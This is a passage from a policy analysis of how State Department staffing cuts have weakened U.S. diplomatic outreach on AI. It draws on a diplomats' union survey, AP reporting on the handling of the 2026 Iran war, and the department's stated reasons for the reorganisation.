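The department could avoid much of the delay. Not every release needs a briefing, and one specialist could brief ten governments at a time by video and reach all 50 in a week. Officials might be unwilling to discuss weaknesses in their networks in front of other governments, so some would still need a private conversation. But a small team that gave joint briefings and kept private meetings for difficult questions could do much better than the table suggests.

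### Evidence from diplomats and from the Iran war

There seems to be no study of how staffing cuts have affected messages about AI, so for now outsiders have only indirect evidence. The State Department could do a rough study using embassies' reports on their demarches. It could compare how long delivery took and how many questions went unanswered before and after July 2025, at posts with and without a trained officer.

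*The State of the U.S. Foreign Service* (2026) reports the results of a survey that the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, conducted among its members in August and September 2026. Of the 1,061 respondents, 89% said changes since January 2025 had made it harder to advance American priorities, and 65% said relationships with foreign counterparts had suffered. These figures probably overstate the effect of staffing, because the union opposes the cuts, unhappy members may have been more likely to respond, and the changes include new policies as well as lost colleagues. A better measure of staffing is the share who reported heavier workloads because of shortages, which was 72%, up from 61% a year earlier.

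Some respondents also said that embassy reports had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. If they are right, an embassy might hesitate to tell Washington that a host government found the American case against DeepSeek unconvincing, and hiring more staff would not fix this.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested a part of the State Department that had been cut deeply. *How State Department cuts of Middle East experts affect U.S.'s handling* (Tau, 2026), an Associated Press report, drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials. The Bureau of Near Eastern Affairs, which covers 18 countries, had lost more than 80 staff. A dismissed employee compiled that number by surveying colleagues, and the department did not dispute it. The department had also merged its Iran and Iraq offices, and four of the bureau's five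 supervisors held temporary titles. Those who lost their jobs included 13 Arabic speakers and four Farsi speakers.

The clearest failure of communication was the advice to Americans in the region. The head of consular affairs did not tell them to leave until several days into the war, when most of the airspace had closed. Yael Lempert, a former ambassador to Jordan, called the messages "woefully late and, initially, confusing".

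The department rejected this account. Its spokesman, Tommy Pigott, said the cuts were "not having any negative impact" on its ability to respond or plan, and that AP's sources did not know what they were talking about. The department said it had issued travel warnings since January and had been fully staffed for the crisis when the strikes began. It had helped nearly 50,000 Americans by the time of the report and arranged more than 60 flights.

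Both accounts could be partly true, since the department could have warned people late and then flown thousands of them home. It is harder to tell whether the missing staff caused the delay. President Trump said that nobody had expected Iran to strike American allies, although earlier war games had predicted it. Chris Backemeyer, a former senior official in the bureau who has since run for Congress as a Democrat, said the leadership did not want advice from career staff. If so, the leadership might have ignored accurate memos from 80 more experts. The Biden administration had not made these cuts, and its withdrawal from Afghanistan also went badly.

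The Middle East experts had knowledge the department could not replace in a few days. More than 250 diplomats it had chosen to lay off were still on its payroll when the war began. Many volunteered to come back, but the department had not accepted their offer by the time of the report. An AI emergency might leave even less time, and many of the dismissed technology specialists were civil servants who had already left.

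### The case for the reorganisation

The State Department's leaders had real problems to fix. In a letter to Congress quoted by PBS News, the department said it was reorganising more than 300 bureaus and offices and eliminating those whose work was unclear or overlapped. Secretary of State Rubio blamed a "bloated bureaucracy". Officials told Fox News that every independent bureau had its own personnel department and that more than 60 offices were making payments. A diplomat who needs clearance from a dozen offices to send a cable would benefit from having fewer offices to consult.

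Officials in the cyber bureau told the GAO that some of their work on AI overlapped with the special envoy's. Merry Walker, a foreign service officer who worked for the envoy, told FedScoop that a reorganisation made sense to her because some science and technology work was redundant. She was surprised when the department then laid off AI teams even though the administration called AI a priority.

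A merger could well have improved how the department explains AI to other governments, because it would have given foreign ministries one office to call, where AI specialists, cyber diplomats and scientists worked together. But the department dismissed many of the specialists and split the cyber bureau among several parts of the organisation, so it lost most of that benefit.

The department also said it had designed the layoffs to protect its core functions, and it seems to have protected its ability to send messages. In April 2026, nine months after the layoffs, it sent its cable about distillation to posts around the world. A few people can write a cable, and a computer network delivers it to 260 posts as easily as to ten. Answering the questions that come back takes more people, and nobody outside the US government knows how many came back or were answered.

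Keeping those people would have been cheap. The cyber bureau received about $24 million a year for its 108 positions, or roughly $220,000 each. At that rate, the five bilateral specialists and the envoy's five civil servants would together have cost about $2.2 million a year. According to CyberScoop's article, replacing them will take years because people with these skills will have found better-paid jobs.
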